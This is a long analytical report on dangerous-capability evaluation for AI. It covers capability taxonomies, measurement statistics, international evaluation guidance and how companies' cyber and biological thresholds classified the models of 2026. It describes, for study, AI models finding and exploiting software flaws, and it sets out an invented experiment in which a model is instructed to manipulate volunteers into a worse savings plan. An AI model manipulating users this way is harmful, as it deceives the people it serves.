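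OpenAI's GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale. The researchers then ran 15 language models on the questions. For each scale, they took the questions whose highest rating was on that scale and found the level at which a model had a 50% chance of success, which they call the model's ability. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science. Adding more hard questions would lower the model's average score but leave its measured ability roughly the same.

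The method lets evaluators compare a model's abilities with the demands of a question it has never seen. Suppose a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because the question demands 4 on the second scale and the model has only 2. On unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks, these ratings gave better predictions than the paper's baseline statistical methods. The ratings also showed that many benchmarks test something other than their names suggest. TruthQuest, for instance, targets a single area but also makes high demands in others.

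This experiment is the best evidence for the view, because its categories of ability help to predict results. But it used text-only questions and models from around 2024, and the method may not work as well for agents carrying out a long attack.

The four maps divide the same abilities in different ways:

| Ability | Fang and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
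| Language | Two domains, for literal and contextual meaning | Split between perception and generation | Two scales, for comprehension and expression | One indicator |
| Memory | A primitive domain | A basic faculty that includes knowledge | No scale, but five for knowledge | Combined with knowledge and learning |
| Metacognition | An integrative domain | A basic faculty | Three scales, including critical thinking | Combined with critical thinking |
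| Social ability | Two domains in different layers | A composite faculty | One scale | One indicator |
| Creativity | An integrative domain | No separate faculty | No separate scale | One indicator |

Burnell and colleagues treat metacognition as a building block, while Fang and colleagues place it in the top layer, although both taxonomies come from the study of human thinking. Burnell and colleagues also considered a faculty for creativity and decided it would be hard to isolate and score objectively. So basing categories on underlying abilities doesn't by itself produce a single list.

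Prunty and colleagues are more optimistic. They profile AI systems on their own set of 18 capabilities and find that it "converges substantially" with other recent sets. But three of the paper's five authors also worked on the general scales, and these taxonomies all draw on similar psychology, so we should expect some convergence even if that psychology fits machines badly.

### What factor analysis can and cannot show

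Factor analysis starts from test scores instead. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains the reasoning. If several benchmarks measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others (convergent validity). Scores should be less closely related between benchmarks that measure different abilities (discriminant validity).

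Factor analysis looks for a small number of hidden abilities, called factors, that would produce the observed correlations. With two factors, the model for each test is:

**score = (loading 1 × ability 1) + (loading 2 × ability 2) + whatever is particular to the test**

A loading shows how strongly an ability affects a test score. If the scores are on a standard scale and the two abilities are uncorrelated, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings on the first ability plus the product of their loadings on the second.

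In an example with invented numbers, two cyber tests each have loadings of 0.8 and 0.2 on two factors, and two biology tests each have loadings of 0.2 and 0.8. The two cyber tests correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, as do the two biology tests. A cyber test and a biology test correlate at 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. An analyst would probably call the factors "cyber skill" and "biology skill".

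The loadings are coordinates, though, and the analyst can turn the axes. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives:

| Test | Loadings before rotation | Loadings after rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber 1 and 2 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.71, 0.42 |
| Biology 1 and 2 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.71, −0.42 |

All four tests now depend equally on the first factor, which looks like general ability. The second factor is a contrast, so a model with more of it does better at cyber and worse at biology. Allowing for rounding, the correlations are still 0.71² + 0.42² = 0.68 within each pair and 0.71² − 0.42² = 0.32 between the pairs. "Two skills" and "one general ability plus a contrast" therefore fit the data equally well.

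A third description gives the same figures, with each test depending on only one skill at a loading of about 0.82 and the two skills having a correlation of 0.47.

A developer might draw quite different categories from these descriptions. One who describes the results as two skills might set separate thresholds for cyber and biology, while one who describes them as a general ability might set one overall threshold and check for models that are much stronger in one subject. Analysts often prefer the rotation in which each test depends mainly on one factor because it is easier to interpret, but this is only a preference about how to present the results.

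The scores rule out a single factor, which could not produce a correlation of 0.68 within both pairs and only 0.32 between them. Experiments could narrow the choice further. If a developer trained a model only on biology and its cyber scores stayed the same, that would make two separate skills more plausible.

Factors also depend on which models are tested. A pool of small and large models tends to produce a strong general factor because the large ones do better at nearly everything. Zhou and colleagues point out that the factors found in language models changed within months as researchers analysed new sets of models. They avoid this problem by using their own scales and estimating each model's abilities from its results alone. But they chose the scales by judgement, and the scores don't show that the choice was right.

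### The same answers under different theories

In *Position*, a paper for the ICML machine-learning conference, Jo and Wilson (2026) argue that every score depends on some theory of capability. Using a plain average means assuming that each question is equally informative. Item response theory, which many standardised exams use, gives more credit to a model that succeeds on hard questions. Other theories treat capability as a set of skills, and differ on whether a question requires all the relevant skills or just one.

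Jo and Wilson applied four theories to the answers of seven small open models on eight tasks. The average and item response theory generally ranked the models in the same order, but their estimates of a model's ability sometimes differed. One Qwen model answered the same share of questions correctly on two tasks, yet item response theory estimated its ability as higher on the task with harder questions.

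The theories differed more over individual skills. Several models did badly at recommending films. One theory linked this task to social reasoning but did not include world knowledge, so the failures counted as evidence of poor social reasoning. Another theory included world knowledge, and many of the failures counted against that skill instead, so the same answers gave the models markedly higher scores for social reasoning.

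The same difficulty arises with GLM-5.2. Whether its failure is evidence of weak cyber skill or weak planning depends partly on which skills the evaluator has linked to the step where it stalled. Jo and Wilson do not consider any theory strictly better than the others. They ask evaluators to state which theory they used and, where possible, to check their results under another.

### Whether people sort tasks the same way

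A category is not much use if two people applying its definition reach different answers. The simplest check is how often they agree, but they would sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

**kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)**

It is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they do no better than chance.

Suppose two people sort 100 tasks by whether they require planning:

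| | Second person: planning | Second person: no planning |
|---|---|---|
| **First person: planning** | 40 | 10 |
| **First person: no planning** | 10 | 40 |

The two raters agree on 80 of the 100 tasks. Each says "planning" half the time, so by chance they would both say "planning" on 25 tasks and both say "no planning" on another 25. Chance agreement is 0.5, and kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

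Now suppose the category is a rare one, such as moral reasoning. Each person applies the label to 10 tasks, but they never choose the same ones. They still agree on the 80 tasks that neither labeled. This time chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, slightly higher than their actual agreement of 0.80, so kappa is −0.11.

Fang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.70, which is reasonably good, for two cognitive science experts who labelled the same 50 papers. As the paper words it, the figure measures how well the experts agreed with each other, so it doesn't show how well the language models that did the mapping matched either of them. It also doesn't show much about rare categories, because a random sample of 50 papers would probably include none on moral reasoning.

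Zhou and colleagues used a different measure, r_WG, because their raters gave levels instead of yes-or-no labels. In its usual form, r_WG compares the spread of the ratings with the spread expected if people chose levels at random. If five people rate a question 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, r_WG is about 0.90. Agreement among five raters averaged 0.83 across the 18 scales, ranging from 0.70 to 0.91. The 0.83 average is not directly comparable with Fang's 0.70 because the measures and tasks differed.

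The five raters then settled on agreed levels, which Zhou and colleagues compared with GPT-4o's. Average agreement was 0.86, but the paper calls it r_WG in one place and a Spearman correlation in another. A Spearman correlation compares only the order of the ratings. If GPT-4o had rated every question one level too high, its correlation with the human ratings would still have been perfect, but every estimate of a model's ability would have been off by a level.

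High agreement shows that people understand a category's definition. It doesn't show that the category corresponds to anything in the models.

### From skills to dangers

None of these maps has a heading for cyber attacks or biological weapons. The general scales group biology with chemistry and astronomy on one knowledge scale, and computer science with mathematics on another. A question about making a virus more transmissible could have the same ratings as one about the life cycle of stars. Researchers could divide the scales more finely, but virology and astronomy might well require the same skills, so the reason for separating them would be the harm that virology can do.

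Harm also depends on access, intent and defences, which are not skills. For example, theory of mind helps a model both teach a child and deceive a pensioner, and which it does depends on what the user wants and how the model tends to behave. In the expected-harm calculation, skill mainly affects the chance of success, which also varies with the target.

Burnell and colleagues accept much of this. Their taxonomy excludes a model's propensities, although they consider these critical for decisions about release. They also say that cognitive tests cannot replace trying a system in the setting where people will use it. Propensities may eventually have their own scales. In *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a co-author of the general-scales paper names them as a promising extension, and *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) addresses measuring propensities alongside capabilities.

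The setting can make an easy task hard. Barres, Barton and colleagues (2026), in *Harder Than the Task*, give the example of working out employees' service dates after a merger. The calculation is trivial, but the facts may be scattered across a handbook, a merger agreement and several people, some of them bound by confidentiality. Of 522 prominent benchmarks, only 118 were presented as testing any difficulty of this kind. Intruders in a company's network face such difficulties too, for instance when they must find out who can approve a payment in order to steal money.

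The measurements would also need to change. The general scales define ability as a 50% chance of success, which is sensible for predicting whether a model will answer a question correctly. But an attacker may be able to keep trying, and a model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Knowing that a model beats 99% of ordinary adults is also little help in judging whether it could replace one of the few hundred specialists in Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons.

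A map of skills can still help evaluators once they have a list of dangers. Prunty and colleagues asked 410 employees which cognitive capabilities mattered most for their work, then used the answers to estimate how well six AI systems would suit those jobs. Biosecurity experts could similarly identify which capabilities matter most at each stage of an attack, and evaluators could then estimate how well AI systems would suit each stage. If sustained attention mattered at the stages where most attackers now fail, evaluators would have a reason to test for it, even though no safety framework lists it as a danger.

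The employees' answers show only how much each capability matters relative to the others. To set a safety threshold, the experts would also have to say what level of capability each stage requires, much as Zhou's raters did for exam questions. They would first need to choose which attacks to analyse by judging which harms are likely and severe enough to matter.

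## The case for standardising methods and reporting before categories

Two evaluators can classify The Last Ones differently and still run it in the same way. If both allow 100 million tokens, switch off the same safeguards and count steps by the same rule, each can use the other's results. This suggests that evaluators should first agree on how to define, run and report a test, and debate categories afterwards. Carro and colleagues come close to this view, since they want to standardise concepts, methods and reports "without imposing new taxonomies or rigid formats".

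Agreement on categories might then follow, because researchers can use comparable results to check whether models perform similarly on the tasks grouped under a heading. This has not clearly happened yet for dangerous capabilities, but governments have begun to agree on methods.

### What government institutes agreed in February 2026

The main forum is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are government bodies from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. China, where the developers of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 are based, is not a member.

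Members met in San Diego in December 2025 and published the results two months later. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points of agreement:

- Evaluators should state what a test is for before they develop or run it.
- They should describe their methods fully enough for others to repeat the work.
- The set-up should suit the purpose, which may be to find a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use.
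- Evaluators should check the quality of both the design and the results, for example by reading transcripts.
- Each evaluation needs its own description in the report, including how the evaluators drew out the model's abilities.
- Non-specialists should be able to understand the main findings.
- Results should come with estimates of uncertainty, and tests should resemble real use.
- Evaluators should consider other languages and cultures, because safeguards may work differently there.

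NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, called this a "preliminary consensus" in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). It also said CAISI would keep advocating for US interests in the Network. Governments with different interests could agree to all eight points because none requires a view on which capabilities are dangerous.

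The members left five questions open. They had not settled what to prioritise when money is short, how much to disclose, how flexible report templates should be, or how to test whole AI systems as well as the models inside them. They also disagreed about whether evaluations should use "risk models", which explain how the thing measured could lead to real harm. This last question is the closest to the dispute over categories, because an evaluator has to decide which harms matter to build a risk model, but not to score models on a public benchmark.

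### The July 2026 best-practice document

The Network finished its first guidance in July 2026, when members met in Seoul. *Best Practice: Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* is for third-party evaluators, who test models that other organisations have built, and it assumes that they will use existing tests. Its key definitions are:

| Term | Definition |
|---|---|
| Evaluation | "A set of tasks presented to a model" |
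| Measurement construct | "An abstract concept not directly measurable", such as mathematical reasoning |
| Capability elicitation | "Experiments designed to unlock or enhance a model's ability", carried out once its training is over |
| Automated evaluation | One with scoring "without direct human judgement of correctness for individual test items" |

The Network adds that elicitation does not always aim to find the most a model can do, though evaluators of dangerous capabilities generally want it to. Two evaluators with different aims could both follow the guidance and report very different figures for the same model, so readers would have to check what each was trying to measure.

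The document prescribes no capability categories. It mentions cyber misuse as a reason for a test and graduate-level science as a construct, but only as examples. Evaluators choose their own construct, define it precisely and state what it leaves out. If the construct has several components, they should measure each one separately or at least avoid mixing them up. That advice would help with a case like GLM-5.2's, where one score could reflect either cyber skill or planning.

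Much of the guidance is about avoiding misleading scores. For example, an evaluator who rewords the prompts until a model does well, then reports its score on the same questions, will overstate the model's ability. The Network suggests using two to five questions for a first look, 70–80% for adjusting the set-up and the remaining 20–30% only for the final score. It also advises using the same scoring rules for every model but allows the prompts to differ, because a prompt that suits a model badly shows little about what that model can do.

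The Network's agreement does not cover tests of AI agents, safeguards or propensities, the interpretation of results, or studies of how much AI helps people. These "uplift" studies are the ones on which biological thresholds depend. The Last Ones is also outside the agreement's scope, although much of the advice would still apply to it. Members agreed first on the tests that are easiest to standardise, and these provide less of the evidence for safety thresholds.

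A well-run automated test may also fail to predict what happens when people use the model. *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, by Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, cites METR's trial of AI coding tools, in which programmers took longer with the tools than without them, contrary to expectations. The tools dated from early 2025, so the result is weak evidence about current ones, but it shows why testing a model alone is not enough.

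More guidance is coming. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the Network will focus next on agents. In November 2026, NIST published a draft on measuring uplift, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence"), and asked for comments by 22 February.

### Choosing the purpose before the benchmark

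The Network's guidance builds on NIST AI 800-2, a draft that CAISI released in January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft's three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results.

In the first part, evaluators should first write down how they will use the results and which construct they want to assess, as Smith (2026) explains in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*. Only then should they choose a benchmark and record whether it measures that construct directly or is a proxy. This order is important because evaluators who start with a popular benchmark may be tempted to name the construct after it. In a NIST discussion of open measurement questions, CAISI observes that claims about capabilities such as mathematical reasoning often do not match what the benchmark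 measured.

Under a reporting standard, a company that measures "cyber uplift" by giving puzzles to an AI agent, as Liu and colleagues did, would label the result a proxy, so readers would not confuse it with a trial on human beginners.

Comments on AI 800-2 closed at the end of March. The Network's July document still cites the draft, and NIST does not appear to have issued a final version since. In August, NIST released another draft, AI 200-2. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes its four-stage method for organisations to build their own evaluations instead of using "one-size-fits-all tests". International standards bodies have their own project on testing AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8.

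### Accuracy on a test and on similar questions

A second NIST publication, AI 800-3, covers what a percentage score means. NIST's *New Report* defines "benchmark accuracy" as how well a model does on the questions in a test, and "generalized accuracy" as how well it would do on the wider class of similar questions.

Suppose two models give the same answers every time they take a 100-question benchmark, and model A gets 83 right while model B gets 87 right. Their accuracies on this benchmark are exactly 83% and 87%, so B is certainly better on it. But a different set of 100 similar questions would probably give different scores. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's AI Safety Institute, gives a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89% on similar questions for a model that scores 83 out of 100. By the same kind of calculation, B's interval is about 79% to 92%.

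Overlapping intervals do not prove that two models are equally good. Comparing the models question by question can be more informative, but it doesn't help much here. The best case for B is that it got everything right that A did, plus four more. If the models were equally good and disagreed on four questions, one of them would still be right on all four about one time in eight.

The uncertainty grows if evaluators reserve some questions for adjusting prompts, as the Network recommends. If 25 of the 100 questions are left for the final score, 21 correct answers would give an interval of about 65% to 94%. Repeating questions can reduce the noise from inconsistent answers but cannot make up for having too few questions.

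To estimate generalized accuracy, evaluators also have to say which questions count as similar, so they still need categories. A model that gets 90% on physics and biology and 60% on chemistry has an accuracy on "science questions" of 80% if a third of them are about chemistry and 75% if half are. Evaluators who use the same statistical methods can therefore get different results because they define the class differently.

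Statistical analysis can also show that a category is doubtful. NIST used a statistical model to estimate the difficulty of each question in GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, along with the ability of each of the 22 AI systems that took it. The question writers' difficulty labels, such as "undergraduate" and "expert", were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the AI systems. The labels may be wrong for people too, or different things may be difficult for AI systems. An evaluator who sorts tasks by the expertise a human would need, as AISI does with its shorter cyber tasks, therefore has reason to check whether the order holds for AI. This is the best evidence here that shared methods could help settle an argument about categories, though it concerns levels of difficulty rather than kinds of danger.

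### From a broad concept to a score

Evaluators also need a way to get from a word like "manipulation" to a number. Researchers at Microsoft set one out in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025). They adapted it from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier, who had faced a similar problem with words like "democracy". Evaluators start with a broad concept that includes everything people might mean by the word, narrow it to a precise one, design a scoring procedure to match, and apply that procedure to produce a score.

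Their main example is text that demeans social groups. The third column below applies the same steps to harmful manipulation, with a definition and figures invented for illustration:

| Level | Demeaning text | Harmful manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Broad concept | Anything that might demean any social group | Scams, propaganda, flattery, emotional pressure and other ways of influencing people |
| Precise concept | Text about chosen groups that follows certain patterns, such as comparing people to animals | Using false claims or emotional pressure to get adults to choose a worse savings plan |
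| Scoring procedure | Trained annotators count the patterns in each output | An experiment in which volunteers talk to a model and then choose a plan |
| Score | The total count | The extra share of volunteers who choose the worse plan |

In the manipulation experiment, 200 volunteers talk to a model instructed to sell them the worse of two plans. The model may say anything to half of them, but with the other half it must tell the truth and avoid emotional pressure, and raters check the transcripts to confirm that it did. If 40 of the first 100 choose the worse plan and 25 of the second 100 do, manipulation has raised the rate by 15 percentage points over honest selling. With groups this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 28 points.

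Suppose two critics reject the result. One is worried about elections and thinks a test about savings misses the point. The other accepts the definition but doubts that volunteers behave normally with no money at stake. A more realistic experiment with savings would satisfy only the second critic, who disputes the scoring, because the first disputes the concept itself. Wallach and colleagues argue that separating these disputes also lets more people take part. A person with a disability, for instance, wouldn't need to understand any code to notice that a list of demeaning patterns leaves out calling disabled people "inspirational".

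Benchmark makers often skip the second step. Wallach and colleagues cite StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two tests for stereotyping whose makers went almost straight from a general definition to questions for paid annotators. The annotators had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype, so it is unclear what the scores measure.

*A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems* (Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues, 2024) argues that, besides defining a concept precisely, evaluators have to specify what kind of quantity they want and which conversations or outputs it should describe. The savings experiment measures a capability, because the model has instructions to manipulate people. A developer might instead want to know how often the model manipulates customers without such instructions, which is a propensity. An estimate of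 that rate based on conversations in which testers were trying to provoke bad behaviour would be much too high.

Evaluators can then check the score against other measures. A manipulation score should correlate with results from other manipulation tests. If it also always rose and fell with a model's score for honest persuasion, the test would probably be measuring persuasiveness in general. A developer might still want a manipulation category because of the harm involved, but could not claim that the test had identified a separate ability.

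### Reports that readers can re-sort

Readers with a different list of categories need more than a score for each of the evaluator's headings. They need the result for each task, a description of the task, the tools the model could use and the effort it spent. In this invented report, the model makes ten attempts at each of four tasks:

| Task | Who acts | Tools allowed | Tokens per attempt | Successes |
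|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain how to exploit a known software flaw | A person, with the model's advice | None | 5,000 | 9 |
| Exploit a known software flaw | The model | Command line | 500,000 | 6 |
| Work out why a laboratory procedure failed | A person, with the model's advice | Web search | 20,000 | 7 |
| Run a procedure in a simulated laboratory | The model | Laboratory software | 40 million | 2 |

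An evaluator who classifies by subject would report success rates of 75% for cyber and 45% for biology. A reader who cares whether a person or the model acts can use the task descriptions to work out rates of 80% for advice and 40% for autonomous work. A reader worried about attackers with little money can use the token counts to separate the three cheap tasks, where the model succeeds 73% of the time, from the expensive one, where it succeeds 20% of the time. The tools column also shows that the model could search the web for one of the advice tasks but not the other, so the difference between its scores of 9 and 7 may not reflect its knowledge of the two subjects.

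Long tests need more detailed reporting. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps on The Last Ones, but the average does not show which steps stopped it or how much its attempts varied. With a record of each attempt, a reader can regroup the steps by skill, or apply a threshold that depends on finishing the whole attack. The Network recommends keeping full logs and recording the model version, the settings and the company that hosted the model, since the same model can perform differently on different hosts. Carro and colleagues would also record the form of access, such as a raw connection to the model or a finished chat assistant.

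Evaluators cannot always publish every detail of their tests. Canada's institute favours openness by default but would withhold dangerous material and methods that got past safeguards. It would also withhold some test questions, because developers may train later models on anything public. It suggests telling the public how a dataset was made, perhaps with harmless examples, and giving more detail to governments and other trusted bodies.

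The chemistry benchmark DualChem shows the difficulty. Scale AI, a data company, developed it with NIST's AI testing centre, which had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) by the time the benchmark was released in October 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that it has 600 questions with both harmless and harmful uses, which are held out so that models cannot have seen them before. The best models get about 67% right and answer most of the questions they identify as potentially dual-use. A reader might want to separate what a model knows from what it is willing to reveal, or count only the questions about synthesis. To do this without seeing the questions, the reader would need each question's result, topic and severity. Scale could publish these in a table without revealing any chemistry,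 although very detailed labels might give some of it away.

### Comparable results without a common response

No one has to act on a report, even a perfect one. Better reporting on The Last Ones would not have given Anthropic a cyber threshold to apply to Mythos Preview. Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge that their framework offers no guidance on which decisions a measurement should inform, and the Network excludes interpretation from its guidance. Wallach and colleagues do not claim that better measurement will necessarily lead to better regulation.

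One reply is that evaluators can plan for a decision without agreeing on shared categories. France's national institute for AI evaluation, INESIA, recommends that evaluators first settle which decision a test will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. In the savings experiment, a developer could announce beforehand that it would restrict the model if manipulation added more than 10 percentage points. The result of 15 would then lead to a restriction, although with an interval of 2 to 28 the developer would also need a rule for uncertain cases. But another developer could set the threshold at 30 points, or set no threshold, so planning this way gives each company a reason to act without producing a common response.

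A common threshold needs common methods. The minimum threshold that Anterola and colleagues propose for cyber specifies a token budget, a software set-up and a number of attempts, because two evaluators who chose these differently could reach opposite verdicts on the same model. Agreeing on methods therefore makes common minimum thresholds easier to apply, even if it does not create any.

The objection is stronger when it concerns delay. The Network took 20 months from its founding to publish guidance on automated tests, and it has not yet published guidance on agents. By July 2026, The Last Ones was already nearly too easy for the strongest US models. Governments that waited for complete agreement on methods before choosing any categories would be deciding about models that had already been in use for some time. For cyber attacks, they could adopt a provisional threshold now and improve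 the tests later. They have less choice with biological weapons, because a credible threshold depends on uplift studies that evaluators have not yet agreed how to run.

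## How the lists classified the models and incidents of 2025 and 2026

The differences between lists of dangerous capabilities matter little if every list leads to the same decision about a given model. Supporters of a common minimum think the differences matter a great deal, while pluralists think much of the variety is harmless. The cyber verdicts of 2026 are a good test, because the leading companies word their thresholds differently and AISI has run several developers' models through The Last Ones.

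### Cyber thresholds at three companies

Anterola and colleagues set the published wording of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic side by side. The table below shortens it:

| Company and level | What the model must be able to do | Baseline for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" (April 2025) | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and use of valuable software flaws | None stated |
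| OpenAI, "Critical" (April 2025) | Find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | None stated |
| Google DeepMind, single level (September 2025) | Give enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | A world without generative AI |
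| Anthropic (February 2026) | No threshold | None |

OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's level describes the harm that would follow. Anterola and colleagues think OpenAI's High and Google DeepMind's level refer to roughly the same harm, but they point out that a model could reach the first without reaching the second. For example, a model might be able to break into reasonably well-protected companies by itself but add little damage because criminals already do this so often by hand. OpenAI would class that model as High, while Google DeepMind could place it below its level.

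The opposite could happen with a model that cannot run an attack but writes excellent scam emails for millions of users. It might add severe harm without automating a whole attack or finding any software flaws. It would then meet Google DeepMind's threshold if the company counted mass fraud as a high-impact attack, but it probably would not meet OpenAI's.

Anthropic's position is harder to compare. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic described a model that could "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", but said that neither the exact threshold nor the necessary safeguards were clear yet. It dropped the entry from version 3.0 in February 2026 without settling either question. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic still evaluates its models' cyber capabilities, but its policy no longer commits it to adding safeguards if the results are alarming.

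### From High to Critical at OpenAI

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cyber. It later treated GPT-5.6 Sol as High too. On 7 August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, then unreleased. *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical level on 1 September, and OpenAI released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra.

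OpenAI judged Astra against the Critical wording it had published in April 2025, so a change of list does not explain the new verdict. OpenAI did change its tests, though. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the set of flaws in Chrome's JavaScript software, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers during training, so it built a second set from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol while writing far less, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws. When experts set Astra to work on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, it found new flaws in both and combined them into working attacks.

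The comparison on the second set is the clearest evidence that the models themselves differ, because both were run on the same test. It is more debatable whether Astra meets the threshold's requirement of "many" critical systems. The published examples concern browser software and one operating system, which a strict reader might not count as many. OpenAI's framework leaves room for this, since it bases verdicts on "holistic judgment" as well as scores. Astra may also have met the other condition for Critical, which concerns new kinds of attack, but OpenAI published less evidence about that.

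I would expect most outside reviewers to reach the same verdict on that evidence, but they could not derive it from the wording alone.

In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to vetted customers and also rated it Critical, up from High for GPT-5.6 Cyber. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports OpenAI's claim that its researchers used the model to find 81 unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla, the browser's developer, classed as high severity. The model also helped produce working exploits for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. Because researchers took part, these figures are weaker evidence of what the model can do "without human intervention".

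Both models are now at the top of OpenAI's scale, so the company would have no higher level for a later model that is much better at cyber attacks than either.

### What the Critical verdict required

OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model rated High, and during development as well if the model is rated Critical. When it published its 2025 framework, OpenAI had not yet worked out which safeguards would be adequate at Critical, so the framework required it to halt development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard. OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical.

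OpenAI was late in updating its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August, eleven days after the warning about Astra, that OpenAI was still rewriting it. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI's models were approaching or crossing thresholds first set out in a document much of which dated from 2023.

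Meanwhile, OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. It continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls and delayed a large training run for future versions until 28 August. By 1 September it considered Astra's safeguards good enough for release, though it limited access to the most advanced cyber abilities.

Whether this amounted to the promised halt depends on when the new controls became a "Critical standard", which the framework left OpenAI to decide. The verdict still had practical consequences, because under a list with one cyber level, a company could have put GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra in the same category, and the jump between them would not have triggered anything new.

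### One test range, three developers

The Last Ones helps to separate the effect of the lists from the effect of the models:

| Model | Result on The Last Ones | Developer's cyber verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Weaker than Mythos Preview | Reached a threshold that required extra safeguards |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Finished 3 of 10 attempts, and 6 of 10 in a later evaluation | None, because Anthropic had no cyber threshold |
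| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | Finished 1 of 10 attempts | None; METR's December 2025 comparison includes no framework from Moonshot |

If OpenAI had built Mythos Preview, it would very probably have rated the model at least High, because it had already required extra safeguards for a model that did worse. This isn't certain, since The Last Ones has no defenders, which makes it a poor test of attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, and OpenAI also uses other tests. But it would be strange for OpenAI to give the stronger model a milder verdict, and the simplest explanation for why Anthropic gave no verdict is its list.

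Anthropic could still choose to restrict a model's cyber abilities, but OpenAI had committed to safeguards in advance. That commitment matters most when safeguards would delay a profitable release. The choice of list therefore changed what the two companies had promised, though the classifications alone don't show how much it affected their actions.

Differences between test runs can look like differences between models. Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones twice as often in the later evaluation as in the first. But if its true success rate had been 45% both times, two sets of ten attempts would differ by three or more completions about a quarter of the time. Mythos Preview would have met a threshold of "succeeds at least half the time" only in the later evaluation, perhaps only because of luck.

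More attempts would settle that kind of disagreement. Agreeing on a list would not.

### Biology and chemistry

The biological and chemical categories look much more alike. OpenAI's High level corresponds roughly to Anthropic's CB-1 category, which covers making and using existing weapons, and OpenAI's Critical level corresponds roughly to CB-2, which covers new ones.

Small differences in wording could still separate them. These models are invented:

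| What the model can do | OpenAI's list | Anthropic's list |
|---|---|---|
| Help a novice make a known weapon but not use it | High | Possibly below CB-1 |
| Help a leading expert develop a new weapon, but give little help to a team without one | Critical | Possibly below CB-2 |
| Replace the leading specialist on a well-funded team developing a new weapon | Critical only if it also helps an expert or works unaided | CB-2 |
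| Complete the whole process of making a known biological weapon without human help | Critical | CB-1, if novices could use it |

The last row matters most. OpenAI would have to halt development of such a model until its safeguards met the Critical standard. Anthropic would put the same model in the lower of its two categories, because the weapon is not new. OpenAI's list gives more weight to how much the model can do alone, and Anthropic's to how new the weapon is. A rule-maker could defend either choice, since full automation would let more people attempt an attack and a new weapon might defeat existing defences.

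Two companies could also use the same wording but test for different things. OpenAI puts chemical and biological weapons in one category, but its framework prioritizes biological tests and treats their results as indicators for the whole category because, it says, biological threats could be more severe. OpenAI might therefore underrate a model that was unusually good at chemistry but mediocre at biology, whereas a company that tested the two separately would not.

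The evidence from actual models is less informative about the lists than the cyber evidence. In June 2025 OpenAI's models were approaching its High threshold for biology, and the company described the safeguards and tests it was preparing. In Anthropic's trials, Claude Opus 4.5 came so close to the warning level that a slightly different group of volunteers could have raised the result above it, even with the same model and list.

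Such near misses matter less when a company acts early. Under its framework, OpenAI starts work on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold, even before formally deciding whether it has. It did this for biology in 2025 and for Astra's cyber abilities in August 2026. If a company acts when it "cannot rule out" that a model has crossed a threshold, a small difference in wording affects its safeguards less, though it can still affect what the company tells the public.

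### Changes between versions

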